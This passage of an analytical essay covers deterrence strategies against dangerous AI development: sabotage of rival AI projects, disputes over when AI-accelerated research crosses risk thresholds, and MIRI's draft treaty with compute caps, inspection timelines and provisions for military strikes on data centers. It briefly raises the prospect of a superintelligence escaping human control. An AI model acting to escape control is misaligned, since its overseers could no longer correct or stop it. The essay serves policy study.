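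People with good information also disagreed about thresholds much milder than full automation. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" another threshold, for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

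A rival government would have to make the same kind of judgment with worse evidence, and might order an attack based on that judgment. Full automation could be easier to recognize than a partial speed-up, for instance if a company stopped relying on its human researchers. But the rival may not have long to look for such signs, since Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

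### Delaying a project or stopping it

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow an AI project, not end it. Developers can restart from an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of tabletop exercises he mentions, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept going at a slower pace. He had not come across a scenario in which even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

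Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic, mainly because they think a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. They also require less of MAIM, which in their view only has to hold off a destabilizing project for some years, until states can move to a sturdier arrangement with better verification.

At least one state has attacked large commercial data centers. On March 1, 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran launched drones that damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon said that drones hit two sites in the Emirates directly and that a strike near a site in Bahrain damaged it. It reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Its cloud services in the region suffered outages, and it advised customers to move their work elsewhere. Iranian media said that the attack concerned the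 centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activity.

The strikes confirm that data centers are easy to hit, even without hypersonic missiles. They provide little evidence about the rest of MAIM, because Iran was not trying to stop a training run, the two countries were already within range of a war, and a cloud company that can move its customers to other regions loses much less than a state would if its only large AI site were destroyed.

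They also do not show that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival's data center in peacetime. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training a large model counts as normal business while firing missiles at a data center does not, and that MAIM requires something close to the reverse. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

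### The rival's calculation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, raised what may be the most awkward objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, and it loses roughly the same thing if it carries on and its rivals sabotage the program, so it may as well carry on.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state values winning the race at 100 and spends 5 on the attempt, and that successful sabotage ends the project for good. Racing has a positive expected value as long as the chance of successful sabotage is below 95%. Few governments could promise that success rate, and if sabotage only delays the project, even 95% is not enough to deter the state.

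So far the rivals have threatened only to make the project fail, which is deterrence by denial. They could also threaten further harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which is deterrence by punishment. If the punishment lowers the state's payoff by another 50 whenever the sabotage succeeds, racing stops being worthwhile once sabotage has about a 63% chance of success. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, which is more likely than denial to lead to a wider war. The calculation leaves out the fear of losing control of the AI, which makes racing less attractive, and the fear that someone else will win, which makes it more attractive.

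The RAND objection is weaker if the red line covers only an intelligence recursion. A state that respected the line could then keep its other AI work, which it would risk losing by crossing the line. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threats are useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions while its rivals still had time to respond.

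Rehman and colleagues also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned that a state might attack too early because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that any race to superintelligence would create the danger of a mistaken attack, with or without MAIM. They are probably right that the danger exists either way, but a state that has prepared its attacks and announced that it will use them can act on a false alarm faster than one that has not.

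Much of this argument depends on how China would behave, which the participants mostly infer from general principles. Hendrycks and Khoja assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Abecassis says his own framework needs to take more account of Chinese perceptions, values and tolerance for risk.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to become resilient enough to deter AI-fueled conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. Such resilience would help against a hostile state with better AI, but it would offer much less protection if the AI escaped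 everyone's control.

Abecassis would keep the threat but move the red line to something easier to see, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centers. States would then deter one another from developing advanced AI at all, and he accepts that this would delay some of its benefits. The new red line would be close to the one Yudkowsky drew in 2023, which also concerned hardware.

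## How MIRI's draft treaties provide for force

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide halt. A hostile review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes them as wanting an international coalition to destroy rogue data centers through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes," even at the risk of nuclear war, because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons." Of these methods, the 2023 essay had mentioned only airstrikes. The word "conventional" rules out nuclear strikes, which some readers thought the essay had proposed.

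Reason called the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and predicted that it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. Two months later, MIRI's technical governance team addressed the charge of authoritarianism in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team concedes that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. It thinks the present course is worse, because a company that built and controlled a superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. But MIRI doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, and for someone who shares that doubt, the main reason to accept the monitoring is the fear of extinction.

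Other readers thought the book's proposals didn't go far enough. One critic argued that if the book is right about the danger, a treaty is hopelessly weak, and only something like a world government, or a global manhunt for people who know how to build AI, would be enough. A defender replied that a few great powers could contain the danger by agreeing to bomb any data center they couldn't monitor.

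### The ban and the agency

The book's website has a treaty that would put such an agreement into law, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. People including members of Congress had asked MIRI what legislation would help. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and describe their numbers as guesses. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had drafted an earlier treaty in 2023, with a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train an AI.

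States that join MIRI's treaty promise not to build superintelligence, which the drafters define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will fit that description, so the working limits concern computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
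- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer's government must report the run in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which can refuse or pause it.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal unless the agency grants an exception, for example for medical technology.
- Further training of a finished model, known as post-training, is illegal above 10²³.

The ceiling is low. MIRI notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit.

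Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into facilities that they declare to the agency and open to its inspectors. Existing AI services could keep running there. A 15-member Executive Council would oversee the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto.

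Gathering the chips in known places also makes them easier to bomb, as MIRI acknowledges. It cites the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran kept its working centrifuges at two declared sites, Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States struck those sites in June 2025. MIRI offers this as evidence that consolidation works, but a government deciding whether to join might worry that its own sites could be attacked too.

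### How far a hidden cluster could get

The largest cluster that may go unmonitored has 16 H100s. At the draft's standard rate of 990 trillion operations per second for each chip, it performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. MIRI assumes that the developer uses a number format that doubles this speed but keeps the chips busy only half the time, which leaves the overall rate unchanged. The cluster would therefore take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

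The same arithmetic gives the times for larger clusters, which would be illegal if undeclared. The last column is for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which GPT-4 was the first model to exceed.

| H100-equivalents | 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | 10²⁴ FLOP (training limit) | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
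| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours |

The 16-chip rule works well against training a large model from scratch but much less well against improving an existing one. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could download a powerful, freely available model and reach the post-training limit in ten weeks.

Better training methods would also weaken the rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that pace, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take a ninth as much, and 16 chips could train it in about 81 days. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, a measure they dislike but consider necessary.

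### One suspected cluster, step by step

Suppose a member state's spies report that another member is hiding 10,000 H100-equivalents. The treaty on the book's website provides for the following:

1. The accuser notifies the suspect, the agency's director-general and the Executive Council. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to the suspected site. The council seeks consensus for up to 24 hours and then decides by majority.
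3. The suspect has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up the hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take Protective Actions, which include military force.

If every party uses all the time it is allowed, inspectors enter after about a week. The hidden cluster could have broken the training limit on the second day, though a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would still be unfinished. If the accuser requests an inspection without waiting for an explanation, inspectors might enter after about two days. Even that would be too slow to stop a cluster of 100,000 chips, which could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 28 hours, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of that size. But breaking the limit would not by itself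 produce a superintelligence. MIRI deliberately set it below the level it considers dangerous.

The inspected state also has some protection against harassment. Inspectors need its approval and normally come from a list agreed beforehand. It need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raises the limit.

### What Article XII permits

Under Article XII, a member may take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working toward superintelligence in violation of its limits, or is about to. The member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. The drafters attach several conditions:

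- Force is a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate.
- The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements."
- It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory or resources or to overthrow a government.
- It must publicly explain its purpose, name the targets and state what would make it stop. It can delay this statement for security reasons.
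- It must stop once the agency certifies that the forbidden work has ended, once the chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or once it decides for itself that the threat has passed.
- The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalize a member that acted without good reason.

These conditions are far more detailed than anything in Yudkowsky's 2023 essay, but two features of the draft loosen them. First, a member may skip the milder measures in an emergency or a "time-sensitive" situation, and nearly any secret training run could seem time-sensitive to a government that fears extinction. Second, the council can recommend an attack, but a member never needs its permission and can launch one based on its own evidence, then account for it afterward. MIRI set deadlines of hours and days, hoping members would wait for a ruling, but acknowledged that no treaty can stop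 a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The definitions lower the threshold for force further by requiring members to assume that any unauthorized AI development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. A company that secretly trained an ordinary chatbot with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore meet part of the test for military action, whatever it intended. The attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate. The presumption spares a government from proving what a developer was planning, which might be impossible, but it makes the case for force depend heavily on a limit that MIRI calls a guess.

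Arms-control treaties often leave the threat of force unstated. MIRI states it because it considers deterrence essential to the treaty, and because an explicit clause can also set limits on force. Yudkowsky defends lawful force on similar grounds in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

### From fifteen council members to two

In the November 2025 report, Scher and colleagues rebuilt the treaty around the United States and China. The two countries start as the only members of the Executive Council and may admit others later. A Coalition Technical Body replaces the agency, and both countries have full access to its information and run their own checks. The training limits and the 16-chip rule stay the same.

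This design reflects who leads in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

The drawback is a weaker check on the two leading countries, the United States and China. In the earlier draft, eight of the fifteen council members could send inspectors into either country. In the November version, the council decides by consensus, so either country can block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it used force wrongly.

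Scher and colleagues kept Article XII almost word for word, but put the treaty's text in an appendix. Their main text has only a mild description, that countries could go beyond sanctions and use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the development of superintelligence. Readers who skip the appendix might not realize that these means include bombing.

MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, says more directly that the agreement recognizes a right to conduct "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" if other methods fail. It also presents the treaty as a way to prevent war, since frightened governments might attack rival AI projects even without a treaty and would do so less often with inspections and a procedure for disputes. MIRI has therefore softened its presentation of force since 2025 but has not softened the clause itself.

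### Self-defense before an attack

Article XII invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs." Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and the people doing it may not intend to harm anyone.

Many international lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. The classic standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means." In 2004, a panel of experts convened by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan similarly accepted force against an imminent attack, but wanted states to take more distant dangers to the Security Council. A training run that might contribute to a superintelligence years later looks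 more like a distant danger.

MIRI's side could answer that waiting makes no sense if nobody can fight back once a superintelligence exists. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, gave some legal support for this view of imminence in 2012. He argued that a government should consider the likely scale of an attack and whether it will have another good chance to prevent it. But he was writing about armed attacks by groups such as terrorists. Extending his argument to a foreign data center would be a large step, and a government could use the same reasoning to justify bombing many other things that might become dangerous.

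Historical precedent also gives MIRI little support. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Osirak, the precedent Yudkowsky cited in 2023. MIRI instead cites Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran, and a 1998 American and British bombing campaign against Iraq. These cases show that states use force against weapons programs, but not that they have the right to. The commentary partly concedes this by calling such action "a reality regardless of precedent."

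The legal case for force is somewhat stronger among members. They would agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it, and a state can consent to foreign military action on its own soil. Lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still count if the government objected at the time of the action. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The surest legal route would be a Security Council resolution authorizing force, but any permanent member could veto it.

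### Outsiders and great powers

MIRI's draft faces the same objection as Yudkowsky's 2023 plan, that countries that don't join never agreed to it. To discourage countries from staying out, the draft bars members from selling AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members without the agency's approval, which it would normally refuse. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join a coalition led by the United States and China, with sanctions for those that hesitate. MIRI says members have no duty to enforce the ban on non-members, but must either help with reasonable efforts to do so or not interfere.

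A state that leaves the treaty remains subject to Protective Actions. It must also give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. MIRI cites as precedent the UN sanctions imposed on North Korea after it withdrew from the nonproliferation treaty and then, in 2006, tested a nuclear weapon. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and it has authority over every UN member. States would not gain that authority by signing an AI treaty.

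A great power poses the opposite problem, because the law might bind it but fail to restrain it. Suppose the United States bombed a Chinese data center under Article XII. China, a nuclear power, would have promised not to retaliate against "measured" action, but it would have to judge whether the bombing was measured before any council had reviewed it. Under the 15-member council, a majority could later rule against the United States, but the council's strongest remedy would be to recommend Protective Actions against a nuclear superpower, which few governments would want to carry out.

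The commentary suggests some alternatives that might work better than the threat of bombing. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could keep important hardware in a third country that would confiscate it if they broke the agreement. MIRI left these ideas out of the treaty to keep it simple. Some need technology that doesn't exist yet, and each country would have to trust that nobody could trigger the switches in its data centers by mistake or by hacking. Still, shutting down a data center is much less likely to start a war than destroying it with missiles.

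### The missing political will

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt any of this soon. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. When they published the report in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote in the abstract that the political will did not exist. MIRI answers that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't," and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change matters quickly. That is possible, but a sudden scare might equally persuade a government to build superintelligence before its rivals.

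Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to a treaty. The United States and China would begin by renouncing first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure. Then they would open secure lines between officials and warn each other before large training runs. Verified limits would follow, and other countries would join later. The early steps would be useful even if the treaty never came about, and they don't require threats of airstrikes.

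The treaty may become less effective before governments are ready to adopt it. The drafters wanted to stop AI before it could do much AI research itself, because inspectors can detect the training of a new model far more easily than they can tell what an existing one is working on. In August 2025, MIRI thought it was not obvious that just running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That assumption looks dated given METR's finding that AI probably accounted for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If people can use a legal model to do forbidden research in a declared data center, counting chips and limiting training runs will no longer be enough, and a government considering an attack may find it much harder to tell which building to hit.
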